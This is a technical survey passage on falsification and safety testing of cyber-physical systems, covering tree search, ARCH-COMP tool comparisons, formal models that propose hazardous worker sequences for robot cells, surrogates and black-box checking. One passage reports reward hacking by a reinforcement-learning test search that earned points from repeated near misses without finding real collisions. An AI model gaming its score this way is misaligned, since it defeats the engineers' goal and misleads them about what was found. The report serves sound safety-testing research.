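*Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) uses tree search for falsification alone, without a model of probabilities. It combines tree search with hill climbing, which repeatedly changes an input to lower the robustness. In the paper's car models, the tree search chooses a region of inputs, such as a high throttle and a light brake, for each of five time segments. Hill climbing then looks for the exact values within those regions that give the lowest robustness.

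The full tree has 813,616 nodes, and the search adds at most 40 of them. It stores the best robustness found below each node rather than the average, so a few bad runs don't hide a good one. The table shows how many of ten attempts broke each requirement within about 15 minutes. Both guided methods used the same hill-climbing program.

| Requirement | Random sampling | Hill climbing | Tree search and hill climbing |
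|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Speed stays at 20 or above in third gear | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Speed doesn't stay between 53 and 57 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Speed stays below 100 until the last second, or above 65 during it | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Engine speed doesn't suddenly drop from high to low | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Fuel mixture stays within 5% of its target | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Fuel mixture is never off by over 1% for four seconds | 10 | 3 | 7 |
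| A floating robot doesn't reach a certain target | 4 | 10 | 10 |

The fourth requirement shows how hill climbing gets stuck. To violate it, the car must exceed 100 and then brake to below 65. The robustness is the larger of the two margins, and at a constant speed of 82.5 both are 17.5. Driving faster throughout increases the second margin, and braking harder at the end leaves the first unchanged, so neither change alone lowers the robustness, and the search has to make both together. Tree search helps because it tries combinations such as high throttle early and hard braking late, although its successful attempts took almost four times as long as those of hill climbing.

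In the third-gear example, the score gives no guidance while the car is in any other gear, and random sampling did better than hill climbing. Random sampling also beat both guided methods on the four-second fuel requirement. Results depend on the settings too. With another hill-climbing program, raising c from 0.02 to 0.5 increased the successes on the fourth requirement from one in ten to nine in ten. Zhang and colleagues chose settings that worked well across these requirements, but an analyst with a new system wouldn't know the right settings in advance.

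The falsification category of ARCH-COMP compares a wider range of tools. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) covers eight tools alongside uniform random sampling, with ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations per requirement. In the part of the competition with a fixed input format, random sampling broke 15 of the 29 requirements in all ten attempts, six in only some attempts, and eight in none. Breaking one of the 15 that random sampling always broke is therefore very weak evidence that a new method improves on random sampling.

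ForeSee, a successor to an earlier tree-search tool, had mixed results. It found violations of the requirement that the car's speed stay below 120 for 20 seconds in eight of ten attempts, while random sampling always failed. ForeSee did equally well on a difficult requirement about the distance between cars in a line. But on another requirement about those cars, it failed in all ten attempts, while random sampling succeeded in all ten, after about 12 simulations on average. ForeSee's tree covers the parts of the requirement's formula rather than sequences of inputs, so these results are weak evidence about tree search over inputs. Khandait and colleagues conclude that no tool has a definitive advantage over the others.

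Random sampling never broke the speed requirement in 15,000 simulations, so by the 3/N rule, at most about 0.02% of uniformly drawn inputs break it. But a driver who presses the accelerator to the floor does break it. Uniformly drawn throttle settings almost never stay at the maximum for 20 seconds, whereas real drivers sometimes keep the accelerator down that long. The bound is therefore correct for the simulated inputs but can't be used to estimate how often real drivers would break the requirement.

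A language model can guess the full-throttle input from the names of the signals. GLLMPro, a new entrant that uses GPT-5, broke the speed requirement with its first simulation in every attempt. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested a similar tool on 21 competition requirements. It needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools for 14 of them, and on six it typically succeeded at the first try. Their tool gives the language model the robustness, the signal names, the recorded outputs and the moment when the run came closest to failing. Familiar quantities such as throttle and speed favour this approach, and it might help much less with purchased software whose inputs have names like "mode 7".

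### Searching over surroundings

In these car models, the search can set the inputs freely. It can't freely set the readings of a camera or laser scanner, because they depend on where the machine has moved. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, March 2026) therefore searches over the surroundings. In its test system, a neural network steers a simulated car using laser scans, and the search places three round obstacles on a winding track to make the car crash.

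The method, called meta-planning, builds a tree in which each node holds a complete arrangement of obstacles and the run it produced. To extend a node, the program moves some of the obstacles and works out when the car's sensor would first have recorded something different. It simulates only from that moment and reuses the earlier part of the run. The most successful versions use a rapidly exploring random tree, a technique from robot motion planning. In 80% of steps they extend the run that came closest to a crash, and in the rest they move towards unexplored arrangements.

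Elimelech and colleagues made 20 attempts with each method on tracks of three lengths. The table gives the average number of obstacle arrangements tested before a crash on the shortest and longest tracks, and the simulated control steps for the longest.

| Method | Tests, short track | Tests, long track | Control steps, long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 84 | 240 | 21,726 |
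| Genetic algorithm | 96 | 211 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 | 156 | 14,411 |
| Meta-planning, nodes chosen at random | 112 | 197 | 12,673 |
| Meta-planning, simplified exploring tree | 57 | 110 | 7,518 |

On the long track, the best version needed fewer than half as many tests as random sampling and about a third as much simulation. Part of that reduction comes from reusing earlier runs, which would also help other searches that change the surroundings gradually. On the short track, the genetic algorithm and the version that chose nodes at random did worse than random sampling.

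Failures were not rare in this experiment. If random sampling needs 240 tests on average, about one arrangement in 240 causes a crash. The study therefore doesn't show how the methods compare on a mature system that fails once in a million runs. Guidance could have a much larger advantage there, or none if the score didn't help locate failures. The study also didn't include Monte Carlo tree search. Elimelech and colleagues present their method as an addition to the existing ones and don't expect it to outperform them in every case.

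### When the simulator is wrong

All these searches examine the simulator's behaviour, which may differ from the real system's. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the searches couldn't find near collisions caused by a noisy sensor or a pilot who ignored an instruction. The simulator also left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before the first instruction. Lee and colleagues think that pilots who receive these alerts are less likely to climb or descend suddenly towards another aircraft, so some of the failures they found are even rarer in reality than in their model. Such an omission can change which failure appears most likely.

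More simulation doesn't reduce this kind of error. Every real failure is either one that the simulator reproduces or one where the simulated run is safe, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of real failures that look safe in the simulator.

Three million failure-free runs make the first term on the right very small, but they don't affect the second. If the simulated arm brakes better than the real one and this hides a collision in 0.1% of approaches, the real failure rate is at least 0.1% however long the simulation runs. To bound the second term, the factory has to test the real cell, perhaps with a dummy in place of the worker. If 300 such tests reveal no hidden failure, the bound on that term is 1%. The same tests would have given nearly the same bound on the real failure rate without any simulation.

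Comparing simulated and real measurements gives more information per real test than comparing only whether the outcomes were safe. Suppose the factory finds that the simulated distance between worker and arm is within 0.1 m of the real distance in every test. It can then count every simulated run in which the distance falls below 0.1 m as a failure. This protects against errors of up to 0.1 m, provided the simulation is just as accurate in situations that nobody measured.

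A guided search can make simulator errors more prominent. If the simulated network behaves strangely when two objects overlap, and this produces dangerous runs, the search will concentrate on overlapping objects. The analyst may then spend time on a fault that exists only in the simulator. For driving tests, Corso and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to penalise inputs that break known constraints, such as those in which other cars ignore traffic laws.

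Replaying each counterexample in a second program is another easy check. The ARCH-COMP organisers do this with an independent checker, which failed to confirm some results, including some from FalCAuN, a tool that learns an automaton from a simulation and applies black-box checking. FalCAuN evaluates signals only at separate moments, so for some requirements it reported violations that disappeared when the checker also considered the times in between. A second simulator can't establish whether the real machine would fail, particularly if both programs contain the same wrong braking distance.

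## Formal models and simulation search compared on human–robot workplaces

Tom Huck and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology compared formal models and simulation on workplaces much like the robot cell. They began with simulation alone.

### Six workplaces with planted hazards

In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) put a virtual worker into six simulated workplaces and used a search program to choose the worker's movements. Each workplace had one deliberate safety flaw. People who had not worked on the search method designed the workplaces, so that the hazards wouldn't be too easy for it to find.

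In each run, the worker makes eight moves of 0.2 s. Each move combines one of six ways of walking or standing with one of six postures, which gives 36 moves and about 2.8 trillion possible sequences. Adding arm movements would make this number far larger, so the program instead checks at every time step whether the worker's arm could reach the robot, including around or behind a fence. A run is unsafe if the worker can touch the robot while it moves fast enough to exceed the force limit for that part of the body. The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people.

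Huck and colleagues compared Monte Carlo tree search with random search. The tree search received a reward for an unsafe run and a penalty for a safe one. The penalty was smaller if the run had been more dangerous. Each method made ten attempts per workplace, with up to 320 simulation runs per attempt.

| Planted hazard | Average runs, tree search | Average runs, random search | Misses, tree search | Misses, random search |
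|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot within reach of an opening in the barrier | 16.3 | 37.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor mat too narrow, so the worker can walk around it | 131.6 | 203.4 | 1 | 4 |
| Reduced speed still too high for a blow to the head | 83.1 | 115.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot stops too slowly behind a light curtain | 14.9 | 28.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scanner zone stops only one of two neighbouring robots | 69.4 | 174.3 | 0 | 2 |
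| Speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 24.6 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 |

Tree search missed the hazard in one of 60 attempts, and random search in seven. If the methods were equally reliable, a result this favourable to tree search would occur about 3% of the time. Random search also needed 1.4 to 2.9 times as many runs on average.

These averages count a failed attempt as 320 runs (Huck, 2024, *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems*). For the sensor mat, this accounts for most of the difference. When tree search found that hazard, it needed 111 runs on average, compared with 126 for random search.

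Tree search's only miss also involved the sensor mat. The worker can walk around the mat on either side and reach past the fence. On the left, the worker can touch a fast-moving part of the arm, and the force exceeds the limit. On the right, the worker can reach only the area near the base, where the arm moves too slowly to exceed the limit. Collisions on the right still scored well, so the search kept producing them and never found the dangerous ones on the left.

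As in the study that placed obstacles on a car's track, failures were not rare, since even random search usually needed fewer than 320 runs to find one. The comparison may not hold for rarer failures.

### Modelling the worker and the robot

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, then studied a workflow involving a worker, a robot arm and a mobile robot. They note that simulating only expected behaviour can miss hazards. In the 2022 study, Huck and colleagues used a formal model to decide which behaviours to simulate.

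In one of their test cases, here called the drilling cell, a worker takes a part from a storage table, puts it in front of a robot, walks away and starts the robot at a control panel. After the robot has worked on the part, the worker stops the robot and returns the part to the table. A laser scanner stops the robot if the worker comes close, but a second start button overrides the scanner so that the worker can watch from nearby. The cell has two planted flaws, the override button and a delay before the robot stops.

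The formal model consists of three automata:

- **Worker.** The worker can walk, pick up or put down the part, press a button, or pull back a hand. Variables record where the part is, whether the worker is in the scanner's zone, and whether the worker is reaching into the robot's workspace. Conditions rule out impossible actions, such as putting down a part that the worker isn't carrying.
- **Robot.** The robot is idle, working normally, or working with the scanner overridden. A safety stop is possible only in normal operation with the worker in the scanner's zone, and the model leaves its timing open.
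- **Safety requirement.** A collision can happen whenever the robot is active and the worker is reaching into its workspace.

Together they have 90 states and 182 transitions.

### Collecting unsafe sequences

Engineers normally use supervisor synthesis to design controllers for machines. They mark the states that the system should always be able to reach, such as having finished a product. The algorithm then computes a supervisor that disables only the events that would make all the marked states unreachable, so it restricts the system as little as possible.

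Huck and colleagues mark the collision instead. The same algorithm then keeps every sequence that can lead to a collision and discards the rest:

1. Combine the three automata into one that contains every possible order of events.
2. Remove each state from which a collision is no longer possible.
3. List the remaining paths from the start to a collision. The automaton may contain loops, so the list is limited to a fixed number of worker actions, 12 in the drilling cell.
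4. Delete the robot's events from each path, leaving only what the worker does.

An ordinary model checker returns only one counterexample at a time, which would be tedious here because a deliberately cautious model produces many false alarms. Supervisor synthesis finds all the counterexamples in less than a second. For the drilling cell, it selected 22 of the 17,441 action sequences the worker could carry out.

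In one of these 22 sequences, the worker starts the robot too early and with the wrong button:

| Worker's action | What changes in the formal model |
|---|---|
| Presses the override start button | Robot is active and a safety stop is impossible |
| Pulls back the hand | Worker can walk again |
| Walks to the storage table | Worker is at the table |
| Picks up a part | Worker is carrying the part |
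| Pulls back the hand | Worker can walk again |
| Walks back to the centre | Worker is in the centre |
| Walks to the robot | Worker is in the scanner's zone, with no effect |
| Puts the part down | Worker is reaching into the workspace, so a collision is possible |

The simulator receives only these eight actions and details such as the worker's walking speed and exactly where the worker puts the part. The simulated robot then follows its own program. Since the scanner is overridden, the arm keeps moving as the worker reaches in. The simulator calculates the distance between the arm and the worker and the force of any contact, and counts the run as unsafe if the force exceeds 70% of the permitted limit. The simulation confirmed that this sequence is a real hazard in the simulated cell.

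The simulation matters more if the worker presses the normal start button, because it then determines whether the safety stop comes in time. A simulator that had to follow a listed order of events would stop the robot at the listed point even if the brakes could not. Huck and colleagues therefore let the simulated scanner and brakes determine when the robot stops, and the outcome depends on how fast the worker walks.

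### Results with equal budgets

The other main test case is a gearbox cell, which Huck and colleagues based on a workplace in a German car factory. The worker inserts bearings into a housing and a cover, while the robot places a gearwheel in the housing. The cell's only safeguard is a limit on the robot's speed. The formal model selected 83 of 366 possible sequences.

Each method made ten attempts per cell and could use 500 simulation runs per attempt, which took about 30 minutes. The two-layer method divided its runs among the selected sequences, giving each about 22 runs in the drilling cell and six in the gearbox cell. Random sampling and tree search also used the worker's automaton to avoid impossible actions, so the comparison measures only the benefit of also modelling the robot and the safety requirement.

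The two-layer method found the most unsafe sequences in both cells. Tree search did better than random sampling in the drilling cell, where unsafe sequences were rare, but worse in the gearbox cell, where they were common.

The sizes of the two search problems help explain this. The drilling cell had 23 known unsafe sequences among 17,441, or about one in 760, so 500 random draws would include fewer than one of them on average. The gearbox cell had at least 55 among 366, or about one in seven, and 500 runs would be enough to simulate every sequence once. Tree search performs relatively worse in such a small space because it keeps returning to sequences that scored well. The gearbox result is therefore weak evidence about searches with far more possible sequences than runs.

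Huck tested the effect of hazard rarity more directly in a third cell, which added a light curtain to the gearbox cell, by varying how quickly the curtain stopped the robot. Tree search did worse than random sampling when the response was slow and hazards were common. As the response became faster and hazards rarer, tree search began to do better than random sampling, and by a growing margin. This test is better evidence of rarity's effect than the comparison between the drilling and gearbox cells, which differ in many other ways. The two-layer method again found more unsafe sequences than either tree search or random sampling.

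Huck also checked whether the two-layer method benefited from its choice of walking speeds and other details. One version tried extreme values first, starting with the highest, and another chose values at random. Both found more unsafe sequences than the simulation-only methods, so the formal model accounts for that advantage. But only the version that used extreme values found sequences that were more dangerous on average than those from the other methods.

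### Where the model and the simulator disagreed

Huck and colleagues compared the sequences that the formal model flagged as unsafe with those that were unsafe in at least one simulation. The third work cell in the table comes from Huck's thesis, which gives slightly different counts for the other two (21 confirmed warnings in the drilling cell, and 45 confirmed and 38 false warnings in the gearbox cell).

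| | Drilling cell | Gearbox cell | Gearbox cell with light curtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible sequences | 17,441 | 366 | 366 |
| Warnings from the formal model | 22 | 83 | 83 |
| Confirmed in simulation | 22 | 44 | 13 |
| False alarms | 0 | 39 | 70 |
| Missed alarms | 1 | 11 | 0 |

In the gearbox cell, the formal model identified 44 of the 55 known hazards (80%), and the simulator confirmed 44 of the model's 83 warnings (53%).

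Most of the false alarms arose because the model divides the workspace coarsely. It records a collision whenever the worker and the active robot are in the same area, even if they are too far apart to touch. Adding the light curtain raised the number of false alarms to 70, because it reduced the real danger while the model stayed the same. These false alarms used up simulation runs but did no other harm.

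Some apparent false alarms may be real hazards. Huck notes that the simulator may have failed to produce a collision only because nobody tried the walking speed or hand position that would cause one.

The missed alarms are more serious because they show that the model wasn't sound. The third cell used the same model as the gearbox cell, but it had no missed alarms because the light curtain made the 11 missed sequences safe.

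### The elbow on the button

In one of the missed hazards, the worker bends over the workpiece and accidentally presses the start button with an elbow. The robot starts and can hit the worker's head or hands.

The formal model treats pressing the button as a separate action. Once the worker is reaching for the workpiece, the only next action the model allows is pulling the hand back. If nobody has pressed the button before, the robot therefore stays idle in the model, and reaching in looks safe. The simulator represents the shape of the worker's body and the position of the button, so the worker's elbow can press the button even if nobody listed this as a possible action.

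Huck and colleagues tried to make the model cautious. It treats every shared use of the workspace as a collision, overestimates the space the worker and the robot occupy, and leaves the timing unspecified. These precautions make known kinds of interaction look more dangerous, but they don't add any that the modeller overlooked, such as another way to start the robot.

If the formal model had allowed the robot to start at any time, it would have covered all accidental starts, including the one caused by an elbow pressing the button. It would also have produced many more false alarms, because sequences in which the worker reaches in while the robot is idle would be flagged even when nothing touches the button.

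Huck and colleagues attribute the missed alarms to their simple models rather than to the synthesis. They are right about the algorithm, which lists every unsafe sequence in the model up to the chosen length. But a more detailed model can introduce new omissions. They warn that a condition in one automaton may accidentally block an event in another and hide a hazard.

### Hazards that every method missed

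The table includes a missed alarm only if random sampling or tree search found the hazard, so it leaves out any hazard that all the methods missed. To count every missed alarm, Huck would have had to simulate every possible sequence with every combination of walking speed and other details, which would take too much computation.

The figure for the gearbox cell is probably the more complete of the two. Random sampling made 5,000 runs over ten attempts, about 14 for each of the 366 sequences. Any unsafe sequence it missed must depend on unusual details, such as a particular walking speed.

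In the drilling cell, random sampling and tree search together made at most 10,000 runs, so they left at least 7,000 of the 17,441 sequences untried. Finding only one missed alarm is therefore weak evidence that the model was nearly complete. The gearbox model looks much worse, perhaps partly because the searches tested it more thoroughly.

All these counts are also based on the assumption that the simulator is correct, so they leave out any accident it can't reproduce, such as one that starts with the worker tripping over a cable.

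### What the cells left out

None of these cells contained a neural network or software that the modellers couldn't inspect. Huck and colleagues knew the few simple rules the robots followed when they wrote the automata, and they had deliberately added the flaws. The override hazard is easy to see in the robot's automaton, which has a mode with no safety stop, and they concede that a real cell is unlikely to have such an override button.

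The experiments show what a formal model can contribute when the analyst understands the system. Huck says that a suitable abstraction is hard to find when neural networks or compiled third-party software influence the robot's behaviour, and that simulation alone may then be the better choice.

The automata for the third cell leave out its light curtain, so the model produces warnings for the same 83 of the 366 sequences whether the curtain works well, badly or not at all. It ruled out the other 283, but only 13 of the 83 warnings were real. An analyst could leave out an opaque person detector in the same way, provided the detector can only stop the robot and never start it.

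All of these comparisons come from one research group and cover three closely related cells. Newer work on formal methods for human–robot workplaces doesn't necessarily add to the comparison. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026), for example, presents a run-time safety monitor with computer-checked proofs and demonstrates it on seven fixed situations, but doesn't search for new hazards.

### Testing a real controller

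Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, studied a system closer to a black box. They connected a simulator to the control program of a mobile robot that carries parts around a factory. The program receives the worker's position from ceiling cameras, predicts where the worker will go and steers the robot accordingly. As a backup, laser scanners stop the robot if anything comes too close. The search treats the controller as a black box, and the study uses no formal model.

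The search controls the worker's walking speed and turning rate. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. Huck and colleagues tested three starting positions and three scanner settings, making three attempts of up to 20,000 runs each for each of the nine combinations.

The better version of the learning program found more collisions than random sampling in 24 of 27 comparisons. In one hazard it found, the worker waits for the robot to pass and then steps into a gap between the front and rear scanner zones.

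The better learning program found more collisions than random sampling, but only slightly more types of collision. Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions by features such as direction and speed into nine types, or eight when the robot had no scanner. Across the nine combinations, the learning program found 62 of 78 possible types, and random sampling found 59. Its advantage was therefore small for an engineer who wants to find different faults, although finding more examples of each type makes a search less likely to overlook one.

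The other version of the program added up the danger score at every time step. A collision was worth at least 100 points and a near miss at most one point per step, but a collision ended the run. The simulated worker learned to step in front of the robot, wait for the scanner to stop it, walk away so it restarted, and repeat. This behaviour, known as reward hacking, earned a high score without causing the collisions the engineers were looking for.

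Ending a run when the worker stayed in the scanner zone too long reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Huck and colleagues then scored each run only by its most dangerous moment, so repeated near misses no longer earned extra points. They observed no reward hacking after this change, and average computing times were 19% to 61% shorter.

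## Choosing and combining the methods

The two-layer method found more hazards than simulation alone in every cell where Huck and colleagues tried it. But they understood every part of those cells, so an analyst whose system has a black-box component still has to choose a method. The choice depends on what claim the analysis must support, what access each component allows, whether equipment can enforce the necessary assumption, how rare failures are, and how much computation a simulation run takes. Settling these points in that order saves work, because an early answer can make the later ones unimportant.

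### From the claim to the method

A design team that wants to remove faults needs a list of hazards, and any search that finds confirmed failures will help. Someone who has to compare the risk with a legal or company limit needs a failure rate, which must be estimated from random runs drawn from realistic conditions. Showing that an accident can't happen requires a proof, and therefore a sound abstraction. Corso and colleagues note that analysts may also deem a system safe once they have explored the possible disturbances adequately and found no failure. That conclusion rests on a judgement of how thoroughly they searched, and it supports neither a failure rate nor a proof.

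The analyst then goes through the components one at a time, first checking the system with the unrestricted stand-in for that component, because a pass makes further work on it unnecessary. If the component's source code is available, a software verifier can check it against a contract. If the component is a network with known weights and a few physical inputs, a verifier can bound its outputs. If the analyst can only run the software, black-box checking is suitable when the software has few inputs and can be reset reliably. For a network that reads camera images, the analyst usually has to estimate errors from samples.

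If the check fails, it shows what condition the component must meet, and the analyst can consider whether a monitor could enforce it. The monitor would need a sensor that can observe the condition and a fallback that is safe whenever the monitor switches to it. If both exist, the proof no longer depends on the component, and the analyst can use the remaining simulation budget to look for mistakes in the model.

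Otherwise, the choice of search method depends on how rare failures are and how long each run takes. Random sampling needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a thousand runs. That takes three hours on the factory's simulator, at 3.6 s per run. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) describes a satellite model that needs 84 minutes per run, so the same search would take 175 days.

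A first batch of 300 random runs gives an idea of the failure rate. If several fail, random sampling is good enough and also provides a rate. If none fails, the rate is probably below 1%, and a guided search may be worth setting up.

| Situation | Suitable method | Strongest justified claim | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other equipment may already keep the system safe | Unrestricted stand-in | Proof for every component with this interface | Component affects the system by another route |
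| Equipment can observe and enforce the condition | Weakest assumption with a monitor and fallback | Proof that depends on the monitor, its sensors and the fallback | Frequent needless stops |
| Purchased software with few inputs and a reliable reset | Black-box checking | Proof up to a stated number of states, or a list of faults | Same inputs give different outputs, or the learned model keeps growing |
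| Network with known weights and few physical inputs | Bounds with splitting | Proof for a stated range of inputs | Time-outs, or tools that disagree |
| Network that reads camera images | Error bounds estimated from samples | Failure rate with a confidence level, for the sampled conditions | New light, objects or behaviour |
| Cheap runs and known operating conditions | Random sampling | Failure rate in the simulator | Simulated inputs that differ from real ones |
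| Rare failures, with a score that falls gradually | Tree search or another guided search | List of failures | Flat scores, or a search stuck in one branch |
| Well-understood system with many possible sequences | Formal model that proposes cases for simulation | List of confirmed hazards | Other searches find hazards that the model missed |
| Runs that take hours | Surrogate refined by failed predictions | List of confirmed failures | Most predicted failures don't happen |

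A system often needs several of these methods, one for each component. Researchers have also combined methods to search a single system for failures. A combined search can still miss a failure, but it may need far fewer runs.

### A formal model with a reserve for other searches

The two-layer method of Huck and colleagues never simulates a sequence that the formal model wrongly treats as safe, so they suggest giving part of the computing budget to a search that doesn't use the model, such as tree search. They did not test this, but their counts give an idea of what it could achieve.

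In the gearbox cell, 11 of the 366 possible sequences were missed alarms. If 250 of the 500 runs tested randomly chosen sequences, they would almost certainly include at least one of those 11. In the drilling cell, there was one known missed alarm among 17,441 sequences, and 250 random runs would have about a 1.4% chance of including it. Even a run of that sequence might use a harmless walking speed and miss the collision.

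The reserved runs are more useful if the analyst uses them only on sequences that the model classifies as safe. The gearbox model has 283 of these, so 283 runs can try each of them once. In the experiments, random sampling and tree search took their actions from the same worker automaton as the formal model, so an action missing from the automaton could occur only by accident, like the elbow on the button. A search that moves the simulated worker's limbs directly could find more of these unlisted actions, but it would have far more movements to try.

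Another remedy is to make the model's safety criterion stricter. Huck and colleagues expect this to reduce missed alarms but produce more false alarms to simulate. They also propose learning automata from the simulation runs and using them to correct the formal model.

### Black-box checking guided by robustness

Black-box checking learns an automaton from a system's responses, and its slowest step is searching for inputs on which the automaton and the system differ. Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, speeds up this search with the robustness score. When the automaton satisfies a requirement, any input that makes the system violate it also exposes a difference between the two. The tool, FalCAuN, therefore uses a genetic algorithm to look for inputs with low robustness. Any difference it finds during this search also improves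 the automaton, even if the input violates no requirement.

The automaton doesn't depend on the requirement, so engineers can reuse it for many requirements. This is useful when they don't yet know the exact limit they want and would like to try several. Waga tested FalCAuN on a model of a car's automatic transmission, using 85 requirements in seven groups of similar ones. One group set nine different speed limits between 100 and 120. Waga compared FalCAuN with Breach, an established falsification program that treats each requirement separately.

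| Method | Requirements broken, out of 85 (average of ten attempts) |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 39 |
| Breach | 65 |
| Black-box checking with random comparison | 77 |
| Black-box checking guided by robustness | 78 |

Most of the advantage over Breach therefore came from black-box checking itself. The robustness score added little on average but made the results more consistent. In some smaller groups, black-box checking with random comparison occasionally failed badly, while the guided version broke every requirement that any method broke.

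The set-up also helps to explain the result. FalCAuN could only release the throttle and brake or press them fully, whereas Breach could also choose any value in between. FalCAuN's restriction makes its search much smaller, and many of these failures happen at the extremes, but it would miss a fault that occurs only at half throttle. The time limits also differed. FalCAuN had four hours per group, and Breach had 15 minutes per requirement.

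Sharing the automaton saved the most time when the requirements were similar. As the number of requirements in one group increased from two to 18, Breach's average time rose from 3.1 to 12.5 minutes, while FalCAuN's stayed between three and four minutes.

Waga also checked whether the finished automata could predict failures of new requirements. They predicted 34 failures, but only five occurred in the transmission model. Most of the others came close to breaking the requirement, so an old automaton is a reasonable starting point for a new search but cannot replace it.

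### A fast surrogate for a slow simulator

When a simulation takes hours, even a well-guided search may not get enough runs. Menghi and colleagues' tool, ARIsTEO, does most of its searching on a surrogate, in this case a set of simple equations fitted to recorded inputs and outputs:

1. Run the slow model and fit the surrogate to the results.
2. Search the surrogate for an input that breaks the requirement.
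3. Run that input on the slow model. If the requirement fails there too, report the failure.
4. If it doesn't, add the new run to the data, fit the surrogate again and return to step 2.

Unlike a sound abstraction, the surrogate can miss real failures. Step 4 corrects the surrogate where it predicted a failure that didn't happen. If the surrogate wrongly shows an input as safe, the search may not run that input on the slow model, so the mistake can remain.

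A full comparison of ARIsTEO with S-Taliro, a standard falsification tool, on the satellite model would have taken about 50 years. Menghi and colleagues instead used five models that run quickly and calculated how long each search would have taken if every run were as slow as the satellite model's. They gave the two tools roughly equal amounts of this estimated time.

ARIsTEO found a violation in about 48% of attempts and S-Taliro in about 24%. The "24% more" violations in the abstract is the difference in percentage points, and ARIsTEO found about twice as many. Its average estimated time was also shorter, at 19 hours compared with 25. The results varied widely between models. On the automatic transmission, ARIsTEO succeeded in 85% to 100% of attempts and S-Taliro in at most 13%. On two models of room heating, both usually failed.

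The comparison somewhat favours ARIsTEO, because Menghi and colleagues first tried 35 kinds of surrogate on the same five models and kept one of the best two. An engineer with a new system would have to choose a surrogate without that information.

The next experiment used the satellite model itself. The satellite had to stay within two degrees of its target orientation for 24 simulated hours while the temperatures of four components varied. ARIsTEO found violations of this requirement and of two variants, in about four hours each. S-Taliro found no violation of either variant in the same time, but four hours is enough for only about two runs of the satellite model. The result is good evidence that a surrogate makes such a search practical. The experiment did not test the refinement step, because ARIsTEO succeeded with its first surrogate every time.

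### Tree search with a map of the requirements

Tree search has trouble when the score doesn't change until a failure happens. In *Online Test Synthesis From Requirements*, Sankur, Jéron and colleagues get a more useful score from the requirements. They write the requirements as an automaton, mark the situation they want to test, and count how many steps each state is from that situation. A run that ends fewer steps away gets a better score.

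The automaton also helps to choose inputs. Sankur and colleagues treat testing as a game in which the tester chooses an input and the system responds with any output that the requirements allow. In some states, the tester has an input that leads closer to the goal whatever the system does, while in others, progress also depends on the system giving the right output. The program calculates both kinds of input before testing begins. It tries only these inputs during the first 30 visits to each node of the search tree, then allows all inputs. It also gives the precalculated inputs preference in the random part of each run.

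The test case is a program for a robot that must pass through ten rooms in a row. Each room is a four-by-four grid, and the robot moves diagonally. A door opens only while the robot is in a certain area of the room, and any contact with a wall or closed door ends the attempt. The program reports which room the robot is in and whether it is in the area that opens the door or next to the door, but not its exact position. Sankur and colleagues planted a fault in the ninth room, where the robot fails to go through the open door.

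For example, when the robot is at an open door, the requirements show that moving right might take it into the next room but moving left can't. They don't show where the walls are, so the search has to find them through its runs.

Each method made 50 attempts of 10,000 runs, with up to 250 steps per run.

| Method | Attempts that found the fault | Average runs when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 0% | – |
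| Inputs from the game, with some random ones | 0% | – |
| Tree search | 0% | – |
| Tree search, game used in the random part of each run | about 63% | 4,662 |
| Tree search, game used in the tree as well | 100% | 1,031 |

Even in a program with only 160 states, neither the game nor tree search was enough without the other. But this is a single example, and its requirements describe the route through the rooms in some detail. The method would help much less with a secret service code in the scanner software, because the requirements don't mention the code and so can't be used to measure how close the tester is to finding it. Tree search would still find the code eventually, since the restriction on inputs is temporary, but that could take as long as trying every code.

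### A decision for the robot cell

The factory has 30 hours of computing time for its cell, enough for 30,000 simulated approaches, and can run 300 tests with a dummy in the real cell. A worker enters the zone about 200 times a day.

The factory needs a proof rather than a failure rate, because even 300 successful tests would not rule out two late stops a day.

The model of the cell fails with the unrestricted stand-in, so something has to ensure that the stop command goes out before the worker is within 0.8 m of the arm's reach. No monitor can tell whether the network has classified an image correctly, but the scanner's raw signal shows when something is close. The factory can fit a separate circuit that stops the arm when anything comes within 1.0 m of its reach. If the circuit takes at most 0.1 s and the arm 0.5 s, a worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.96 m before the arm stops. (A real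 cell would need a larger distance, because the example still leaves out the allowances D and Z.)

The circuit also stops the arm for carts, so the factory moves the cart lane to more than 1.0 m from the arm's reach. The network can still stop the arm gently when a person is between 1.0 and 2.0 m away, so that the circuit rarely has to make an emergency stop.

The model with the circuit passes the exhaustive check, even with the unrestricted stand-in. The factory now uses its simulation budget to look for anything the model left out:

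| Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Sequences that the formal model would call dangerous without the circuit | 10,000 |
| Tree search that moves workers and carts without using the formal model | 10,000 |
| Repeated tree search after any correction | 6,000 |
| Random approaches to the final design | 4,000 |

Suppose the tree search finds a run where a cart rolls against the restart button while the worker is crouching beside the arm. The formal model excluded this run because it allowed only the worker to press the button, and only from outside the zone. The factory changes the circuit so the arm can't start while the scanner detects anything within the 1.0 m line. It also changes the model so that anybody or anything can press the button at any time. The model passes again, and repeating the 6,000 runs reveals no further hazard.

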